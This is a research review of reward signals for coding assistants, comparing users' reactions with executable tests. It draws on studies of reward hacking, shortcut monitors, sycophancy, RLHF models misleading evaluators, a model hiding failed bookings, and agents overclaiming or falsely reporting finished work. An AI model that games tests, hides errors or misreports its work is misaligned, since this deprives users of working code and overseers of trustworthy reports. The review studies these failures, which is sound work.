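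Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they were false positives. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those were also false positives depends on what we expect the test to check. A maintainer has to work with the code for years, but a shop owner who never reads it may not care about its style until a later change becomes difficult.

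The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the results don't show that models can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, although they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader.

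METR found little evidence of the opposite error, where tests reject good patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that failed the tests for 27 tasks and accepted a patch for only one task. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, and a task with an unfair test can still receive only bad patches. OpenAI also deliberately audited the tasks that models struggled with most.

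The low acceptance rate for human patches also supports using tests. These patches all pass the tests, yet experienced maintainers disagreed with earlier decisions to merge them. Expert review covers more of what matters than tests do, but its verdicts can vary between reviewers.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Even when a test is sound, a policy can pass it in ways its author didn't intend, such as finding the original solution, altering the checks or fitting the code to the few cases it can see. The final code is then weak evidence of whether the model can solve such problems.

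The Qwen Team removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, 4.3% of its model's runs retrieved an existing solution in other ways. These runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, so a reward based only on tests would encourage this behaviour. Runs that tampered with the checks passed less often than average.

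The team then trained one model with tests alone and another with tests and a monitor. The monitor checks the record of each run for known kinds of shortcut and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent runs for new shortcuts and adds any recurring ones to the monitor's list.

| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
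|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the other two, shows that the tests alone were misleading. The model trained without a monitor passed more tasks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen it. But it solved far fewer tasks without a shortcut, and the team found that this number dropped sharply late in training while the overall pass rate could stay high.

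The figures probably overstate the monitor's benefit somewhat. "No shortcut detected" means that the monitor didn't raise an alarm, and the second model had trained to avoid those alarms. Some of its passes may involve shortcuts not yet on the list. But undetected shortcuts would have to account for more than the whole 20-point improvement to reverse the result, and the repeated search for new shortcuts makes that less likely.

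A user with a broken program would be glad if the assistant found a published fix and applied it correctly. In training, the same behavior is a problem because the model gets rewarded for finding answers that won't exist for new work. So whether something counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the task, which can't be determined from the tests.

### Independent checks beyond tests

Some requirements are hard to check with an ordinary test. For web pages, the Qwen Team first used a model that judged screenshots and source code against a checklist. This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human judges, but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Training rewards individual answers, so the low agreement matters more than the similar ranking.

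The team's second judge uses the page before scoring it. A model plans a series of clicks and inputs, a browser carries them out, and another model assesses the code and recordings of the session. In training, this judge produced better pages than the static judge did, and the policy no longer earned higher scores by writing longer and longer code. The final score still comes from a model's judgment, but that judgment is now based partly on how the page behaved.

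An agent can also write its own tests for a finished project, which makes the check independent of the user but still dependent on a model's judgement. The Qwen Team tried this on large programs built from a written specification and compared the agent's scores with those from the original test suites. With the team's best instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four versions 67.4% of the time. In earlier trials, it had sometimes repaired the code before grading it or explained away a failing test.

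### Users and tests compared

| | User's reaction | Executable tests |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether the person is satisfied with what they have seen and read | Whether the code gives the expected results in chosen cases |
| Typical false positive | Praise for code with a bug in a case nobody tried | An incomplete fix whose gaps the tests don't cover |
| Typical false negative | A complaint after a change of mind or a network outage | A correct fix with a different function name |
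| Coverage | Any aspect of the work, including taste, but only what the user notices | Only what somebody specified, but including rare cases and old features |
| Delay | Seconds to weeks | Often seconds or minutes, once the tests exist |
| Cost | Little to collect, but users pay for bad answers with their time | Preparing each project and its tests, after which reruns are cheap |
| What a policy can exploit | The user's trust in its explanations, and their limited checking | Gaps in the tests, leaked solutions and access to the checks |

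How often users make the errors in the left column needs to be measured. The demands in the right column can be substantial, because every project needs a working environment before its tests can run, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out. Test results may also provide little information. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the generated tests for most problems helped distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

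### Testing the CSV export

In the shop owner's session, a test that left the end date blank could have caught the crash. It would not have required knowing the owner's wishes, since nobody wants a page that crashes when a field is empty. A program that tries unusual inputs might have left the date blank automatically.

The wrong dates are harder to catch. If the assistant wrote its own test, the test would probably check for UTC dates, because the assistant assumed UTC when it wrote the export. The test would pass, and the assistant could truthfully say so. A more general test, which checks that every order appears in exactly one monthly file, would pass too, because UTC months also divide the orders without gaps or overlaps. To catch the bug, a test has to check for dates in New York time, and the time zone is the owner's decision.

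With such a test, the first response would fail and get a negative reward, whereas Span-KTO trains the model to imitate it because the owner moved on without comment. The third response would also fail, despite the owner's thanks, because the dates were still wrong. But a badly written test could reject good work. If it required a column called `order_date`, it would fail an export with the heading "Order date", which the accountant would have accepted.

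Only the people who use the file can say whether it contains the right columns. A developer could then turn their answers into tests that would catch the same mistakes in later versions of the export.

### What the verifier sees of the assistant's account

In training, a developer normally finalizes the test suite before the policy writes its answer, and the assistant's message doesn't affect the test results. Users respond after seeing the answer, usually along with the assistant's explanation. They can therefore object to problems that nobody foresaw, but a policy can also earn their approval by making its explanation more convincing instead of improving the code.

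Model judges that don't run the code are in a similar position to users. *R2E-Gym* trained such judges on different parts of the agents' records and found that the agents' stated thoughts considerably affected the judges' performance and could mislead them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* reports that such judges sometimes respond to style instead of whether the code works.

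Test hacking can do as much damage as a misleading explanation, but it is often easier to find. An assistant that retrieves a solution or alters a check has to run commands or edit files, and these actions appear in the record. A false claim such as "The dates are now correct" may leave no such trace, so somebody has to check the dates to find the error.

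## The case against rewarding user approval

A user's approval depends on how good the code is and on how good it looks to someone who has checked only part of it. The assistant influences both, because it writes the code and the message describing it. Training on approval makes the whole answer more probable, whether the code's quality or its appearance earned the reward. Critics of approval as a training target argue that a model can often raise its reward more easily by improving the user's impression than by improving the code. The model has to work out that the dates are in the wrong time zone to fix the shop owner's export, but it needs only one sentence to claim "I checked the dates and they are correct", and a similar sentence would fit almost any task.

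If users give more approval to confident answers than to equally good but cautious ones, training on that approval will make confident claims more frequent, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### What pleasing the user looks like in code

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two behaviours: sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user. Training a model to stop flattering users might therefore not stop it from repeating their false claims.

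In coding, agreement is usually the bigger problem. If a user wrongly blamed the template for the shifted dates, as some of Wu and colleagues' simulated users do, a sycophantic assistant would rewrite the template. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) recommends treating a user's diagnosis as one possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for that cause. By contrast, participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had to repair faulty code with an assistant instructed to affirm their beliefs, even flawed ones, and to supply a wrong method if they asked for it.

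An assistant can also please users by hiding errors. It could, for example, make the export catch every error and return an empty file, so the shop owner never sees a crash. It can claim success without checking, or avoid work that might draw a complaint, as Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies over-compliant refactoring (restructuring code too readily on request) as a form of sycophancy that changes the software as well as the conversation.

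An assistant is often right to agree with the user, for instance about which time zone the export should use. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) criticises studies that treat all agreement as sycophancy, because agreement is a failure only when it compromises independent judgement.

### The best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how much rewarding approval can improve code even when half the variance in approval is unrelated to code quality. Suppose that approval is the sum of true quality and impression, meaning everything that pleases the user without improving the code. Across the answers a model might give to one request, quality and impression are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

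The model writes 16 answers, and the user picks the one they like best. The largest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Quality and impression vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winning answer's lead:

```
gain in approval    =  1.77 × √2  ≈  2.50
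gain in quality     =  2.50 / 2   ≈  1.25
gain in impression  =  2.50 / 2   ≈  1.25
```

Choosing by quality alone would have gained 1.77. The user's choice is a flawed measure, but it still achieves about 71% of that gain. This is one reason training on users' reactions can raise scores on independent tests, as it did for Span-KTO.

The result changes if impression varies more or less than quality. If impression has a standard deviation of s, the gain in quality is 1.77 / √(1 + s²), and the gain in impression is s² times as large.

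| Standard deviation of impression | Gain in quality | Gain in impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Quality rises in every row because it is independent of impression. It can fall if the two conflict, for instance because an honest warning about an untested case lowers approval. If impression had a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with quality, the winning answer would on average be 0.33 standard deviations worse than a random one.

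### Why a model that learns does worse

Training on user approval changes the distribution of a model's answers, most of all in the direction where approval is easiest to gain. Picking one answer from 16 only selects something the model might have written anyway, and the next 16 answers come from the same distribution.

Quality soon reaches the limit of the model's ability. If none of the model's attempts gets the time zone right, there is no correct attempt to reward. But the model can write a reassuring description for every task, including those it can't solve, and wording that works on one request will probably work on the next. Training can also make a rare trick common. If an error-hiding export earns approval once, the next version of the model will write more of them, and users will reward the variants they fail to notice. The spread of impression therefore needn't stay at 1. A liking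 for one style of answer that users share would not average out over many sessions, as random noise in their reactions would tend to.

Suppose that approval is the sum of quality and impression, and that each cycle of training adds 1.25 to impression, while quality rises by 1.25 in the first cycle and then levels off at a total gain of 1.5. After four cycles, approval has risen by 6.5, but only 1.5 of that (23%) comes from quality. A developer who tracked only approval would see it rise in every cycle.

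Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a reward model on people's preferences, then trains the policy to score well on it. When this training is weak, the change in any behaviour is approximately

```
β × covariance(behaviour, reward)
```

where β is the strength of training and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if the reverse is true.

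To measure how often agreement earns a higher reward, the researchers took factual questions on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

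Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the request and rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They don't test this, but a coding assistant's users always rate answers to their own requests. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with something false. That requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false, and a developer without a test suite often doesn't know.

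### How much do people reward agreement?

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer in the original question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

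The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for an earlier project. They had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful responses.

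The bias in the data was therefore small, and the objection depends on training making it larger. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. This fits the later theory, in which sycophancy can rise or fall depending on what the reward favours in each case.

### Programs that pass the tests people write

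*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the coding case. It tested whether ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive, would make wrong programs harder for people to recognise.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, and the problems came from APPS, a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if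 it passed every test for its problem.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written for 250 problems, either before or after training. They had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students' overall error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, which suggests that most of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On problems the model failed both before and after training, the students' approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

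The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so the students had to depend more on testing.

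When Wen and colleagues trained another model on the full set of tests, it wrote more correct programs and misled the students far less often when it was wrong. The weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

The experiment is as much a warning about weak tests as about users, because the reward came from two tests. The students saw no friendly message, so the better impression came from the programs themselves. The experiment shows that if training rewards code for passing the checks people usually make, the remaining faults tend to be where people don't look. A shop owner makes that kind of check by opening the export and looking at a few midday orders.

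In a second experiment, the model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the reward did come from human judgements. One reward model was trained on careful evaluations of such arguments, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Evaluators had three minutes per question. Training with the first reward model raised the share of wrong answers they approved from 41.0% to 65.1%, and training with the second raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence.

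These models were all small and are now old. A current model would solve more of the APPS problems correctly, leaving fewer wrong programs to disguise. But people also give stronger models harder work, which takes longer to check.

### A booking that never happened

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied repeated training on users' ratings. In each cycle, simulated users talked to the current version of a model and rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, the method that Span-KTO adapts, and started the next cycle with the new version. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

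In the task most like coding, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few cycles it stopped doing so. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other cases it carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet. A coding assistant could behave similarly after a failed database update, though a developer can usually find the error by checking the log.

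The researchers also varied how many users would reward bad behaviour. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful choices even when only 2% of users approved of this. It did so mainly with those users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible, and behaved normally with everyone else. Although the experiment didn't test this, a coding model might similarly learn to make bolder claims to people who write as if they never check the code, and an average over all users would hardly show it.

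One attempted remedy, similar to the Qwen Team's fairness field, used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter caught less often. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, didn't help much either. Public sycophancy tests often showed no change in the harmful models.

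The results depend on how the researchers set up their simulated users. They show what KTO does when users reward a hidden failure, but not how often real users would reward one. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem, and found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

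The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so we can't say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

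The model's behaviour had looked good in most of OpenAI's evaluations, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions than to the testers' unease.

The A/B test couldn't provide much independent evidence. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would probably pass. Cursor's comparison of Composer versions has the same weakness.

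By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had been monitoring user feedback among other signals, which gives some support to Cursor's view that real users expose a bad reward quickly. But the flattery was plain to anyone who read ChatGPT's answers, so it was easier to notice than wrong dates in an export that looks correct.

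In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A rating from the shop owner after a month would reflect the accountant's discovery. That would be a clear improvement, although even a late rating only covers the faults somebody has noticed.

### Sycophancy in current coding agents

Recent studies have found related behaviour in models released in 2026. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work in front of it and then reads a false claim, in a message or file, that this work caused a later problem. The agent can't reach the system that holds the facts needed to check the claim, so it should keep the work and ask for evidence.

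Fourteen models running in Claude Code damaged work that was already correct in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the constraints that made the setting necessary, then deleted it and cut off the site's secure connections. The stronger models often cited evidence that the work was correct before damaging it, so they hadn't just overlooked the evidence.

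We might expect this behavior from a model rewarded in training for giving in to complaints. But the study doesn't compare models before and after such training, so it can't identify the cause. The software around the model also matters, since Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents.

The main results also cover only false accusations, so a model that ignored every complaint would get a perfect score, even though it would fail users whose complaints were correct. Still, when Mao and colleagues told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence the models could check, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%.

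False claims of success are still common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

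Errors in coding agents' reports on their own work tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy, because their requests contained no opinion for the agent to echo. Overclaiming would still earn approval from anyone who believed the report, but these models may not have learned it from approval. A reward based only on tests doesn't depend on the final message, so it doesn't penalise a false report. Models trained mostly on tests could have learned to overclaim from the examples they imitated, or from judges that credited work because the agent said it was done.

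### Do developers find out by running the code?

Developers can reasonably object to much of this evidence, because claims about code are often easier to check than advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never learn whether it was right, but a developer who is told that the server now starts can try starting it. Users should therefore discover false reassurance sooner in coding than in conversation, and their complaints would reduce the reward.

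Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found that 37.2% of 435 reports sampled from real sessions in the *SWE-chat* data contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. These claims ranged from miscounting files to reporting a fix that didn't work. The researchers also studied claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of those they could classify, the agent had overstated its success.

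Some users discovered the agent's false claims by running the code. In one session, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it straight away, and it hung. Users showed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages while dealing with such problems, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. A system that learns from complaints would therefore penalise many of the false claims that users discover.

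In some of the other cases, running the software normally would not have revealed the error. One agent had to make sure that certain database tables had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped tables whose keys already had a particular form. Only a later reading of the source code revealed this. In another session, the agent announced that production was "deployed and healthy" when the old version was still running. Opening the site would have shown that it worked, but not that the fix was missing.

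The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Their error rate probably doesn't apply directly to working developers, who may use a program for months and know what they need from it. But many developers check less than the students did. The developers in *Programming by Chat* often left the checking to the assistant, and Yang and colleagues point out that people increasingly hand over a task and return only to read the report.

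In the calculation, running the code reduces the spread of impression. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.5, choosing the best of 16 answers improves quality by 1.58 instead of 1.25. Coding users are probably better judges than people rating a chatbot's advice. But once they reliably catch crashes, the impression that remains depends mostly on faults they rarely encounter, and further training can still reward a model for leaving those faults in.

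A developer can reduce this reward by checking the agent's claims against its records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It could catch an assistant falsely claiming to have run a test. But if the assistant accurately reported a test that checked for the wrong thing, such as UTC dates in the shop owner's export, there would be no unfaithful claim to detect.

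## How accurately users' reactions measure the quality of code

Users' reactions measure code quality well if users complain about most faulty answers and few sound ones. Studies of real sessions mostly record what users said without testing the code, so they don't directly show how often users complain about either kind of answer.

### A thousand answers

Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 answers contain a fault. Users notice 60% of the faults and complain whenever they notice one. They also complain about 5% of the sound answers, for instance because they have changed their minds or blame the assistant for a network outage.

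| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 complaints, 120 (75%) concern a real fault. Of the 840 answers without a complaint, 80 (9.5%) are faulty. Complaints and silence are both useful evidence, because 20% of all answers are faulty, and an answer is nearly four times as likely as average to be faulty if the user complains and about half as likely if the user doesn't.

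Silence is much less useful if users notice fewer faults. If they noticed only 20% of the faults, half of all complaints would be wrong. Of the answers without a complaint, 17.4% would be faulty, compared with 20% of all answers, so a developer would learn almost nothing from silence.

Complaints also become less reliable as the assistant improves. If 50 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the same users would catch 30 faults and complain about 47 or 48 sound answers, so only 39% of complaints would be right. The users would judge code just as well, but they would have more sound answers to complain about. An accuracy figure measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for a better model.

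The 5% is a guess. It may be too high, because the Qwen Team's judge rated fewer than 1% of complaints as unfair, though the judge didn't run the code.

### Pushback in half of all messages

The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* gives the broadest picture of how developers react. In the Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of messages and interruptions in another 4.5%, about half in total. Yet a model that rated each session from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. A lot of pushback must therefore be ordinary steering on the way to an acceptable result.

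Some interruptions were not reactions to code. In 14.7% of interrupted responses, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends its planning, although this tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls. In those cases, the user usually interrupted before the agent had changed anything.

Users' decisions to keep or delete code are an imperfect measure of its quality, though they may seem more objective than comments. Of the code the agent wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, or 65.4% if we leave out lines that the agent itself later replaced. People deleted most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 cases the code hadn't reappeared in the commit in any form, so users had dropped it. But we can't tell from the data whether that code was wrong or had just served its purpose, as a debugging script might.

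The share also changes with the sample. It was 44.3% in the first release of *SWE-chat*, in April. By September, the sample had grown from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of the sessions, down from 85%. Agents may have improved in those months, but the change in the sample could explain some or all of the increase in the share.

Baumann and colleagues also made one check that didn't depend on users. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the new findings.

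| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that reached a commit | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| User and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, although those commits introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as commits written by people alone. Users pushed back at a rate of roughly 46% in all three groups. If their reactions reflected security, we would expect them to complain more and keep less code in the group where the agent wrote nearly everything. The researchers caution that users may have accepted more because they checked less, and the vulnerabilities support this. The researchers also cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with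 AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code but felt more confident that it was secure.

The comparison has limits. A Semgrep finding is a warning that may not matter in practice, and a third of the new findings came from one rule about version labels in GitHub's automation files. People may also choose different kinds of projects when they let an agent write everything. Finally, users may be much better at noticing crashes or wrong results than security flaws, which rarely show up in normal use.

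The sample is also unusual. All 589 users had chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. If a user abandons the agent's work entirely, the session never enters the data, so the data may leave out many of the strongest negative reactions. The average success rating was 73.2, but if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

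### Why does Qwen count so many fewer complaints?

In *The Verification Horizon*, 20% of follow-up messages are negative, compared with 50% in *SWE-chat*. This difference doesn't show that Qwen's users were more satisfied or that its assistant was better.

The 50% includes interruptions and changes to the requirements, such as "actually, let's do X instead", which Baumann and colleagues count as a correction. The Qwen Team's judge usually marks calm changes of mind and doubtful cases as neutral, whereas the *SWE-chat* judge has to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if the message contains words such as "wrong", "undo" or "you missed". The users also differ, since Qwen's data comes from senior engineers at one company and *SWE-chat*'s comes from open-source developers.

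Leaving out opening messages raises the Qwen Team's percentage, so this difference can't explain why the percentage is lower.

Definitions alone can create an even larger gap. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 41% of messages in the first release of *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 sessions from that release in their study of 20,574 sessions, published in May 2026. Those sessions made up more than two thirds of their command-line sessions, yet across all their command-line sessions they found only 5.1 episodes of disagreement per 100 user messages, about one eighth of Baumann and colleagues' rate. An episode can span several messages, and Tang and colleagues kept only episodes with clear evidence in the conversation.

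A developer can compare complaint rates between two versions of an assistant if the users, tasks and labelling rules stay the same, but these rates don't estimate how often the code was wrong.

### Faults that nobody reports

Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to object in words when an agent breaks a rule or does more than they asked, but may fix a small coding error in the editor without comment. Logs therefore capture these violations more completely than bugs. In the study's data, 38.3% of episodes involved a broken instruction and 17.8% involved faulty code. An episode could have several labels, but most of these objections were about something other than a bug. A model trained with all of them as negative rewards would probably learn more about following instructions than about writing correct code.

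What people report varies with where they work. Faulty code appeared in 22.9% of the episodes from code editors and 8.5% of those from the command line. Editor users usually have the code in front of them, which may help them spot mistakes. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting isn't necessarily the cause.

In the few episodes where the conversation showed that the problem was resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91.5% of cases and without any objection in only 3.0%. The 3.0% is probably too low, because an error that the agent corrects before the developer sees it normally leaves no disagreement to count. Still, users who notice a fault and say nothing can't rely on the agent to find it later.

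Users can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure "visible" if the user reacts to it and "invisible" if the user doesn't, even if the user thanks the AI. A "mixed" conversation has both. The shop owner's session is mixed because the owner reported the crash but missed the shifted dates. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses more detailed categories from Potts and Sudhof, including the "walkaway", where the user leaves without saying that the problem is unsolved. According to the definition, this type is the hardest to identify because the missing reaction is the only sign. A user who got what they needed may also leave without reacting.

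Many users don't read the code closely enough to find such faults. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 1.1 million public projects that adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025, and considers it unlikely that people thoroughly review everything these tools write. It also describes how code from people and agents gets mixed, often with no record of who wrote which line. This makes it harder to trace a fault found late to a particular session.

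It is uncertain how many faults surface late. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts two studies. Xu and colleagues linked the adoption of AI tools to more rework and review, while Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people could maintain the code afterwards. Neither finding shows what share of approved answers later turned out to be wrong.

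### Complaints about something other than the code

A sincere complaint can still be a poor reason to penalize the answer. In 15.4% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the developer's instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. Agents seldom ask about such gaps; in *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of its responses. If an agent guesses wrong instead, the correction shows what this user wanted, but another user with the same request might have welcomed the answer.

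Pushback also varied with the kind of work. Baumann and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found it was most common, at 74%, in work on user interfaces and in debugging version-control records. Interfaces are easy to judge because the result is on the screen, and people have strong opinions about them. Most of the version-control messages came from Entire.io's own project, whose developers specialise in that subject. Agents may have done worse on these topics, but the high rate of complaints could also mean that the users were unusually able or willing to criticise.

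Some users object more than others. A model sorted *SWE-chat* sessions by user behaviour into types such as "expert nitpickers", who correct many details, and "vague requesters", who leave most decisions to the agent. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions matched that user's most common type, so these habits are fairly stable. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern within projects. The chance of a disagreement in a session was 51.9% if the previous session had one, and 33.6% otherwise. This may be because some projects are harder or because some users speak up more. Training a model on every complaint equally will give the most influence to the users who complain most.

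Liu and colleagues found that even praise can mean different things in different groups of users. They examined two collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, where people mainly test models, and WildChat, where they mostly have real tasks. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were clearer and more demanding than average, so users may have been rewarding good answers to hard questions. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised answer in both collections would therefore reward some harmful ones.

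They also found that feedback is concentrated in later messages. In the LMSYS conversations they labelled by hand, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Much of this feedback was negative. People presumably stop once they have what they want, so conversations that continue tend to be those with a problem. Feedback from long sessions therefore over-represents difficult tasks and dissatisfied users. In coding, a session may also be long because the project is large and going well, so a late message may be weaker evidence of a problem.

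### Mixed results from training on chat feedback

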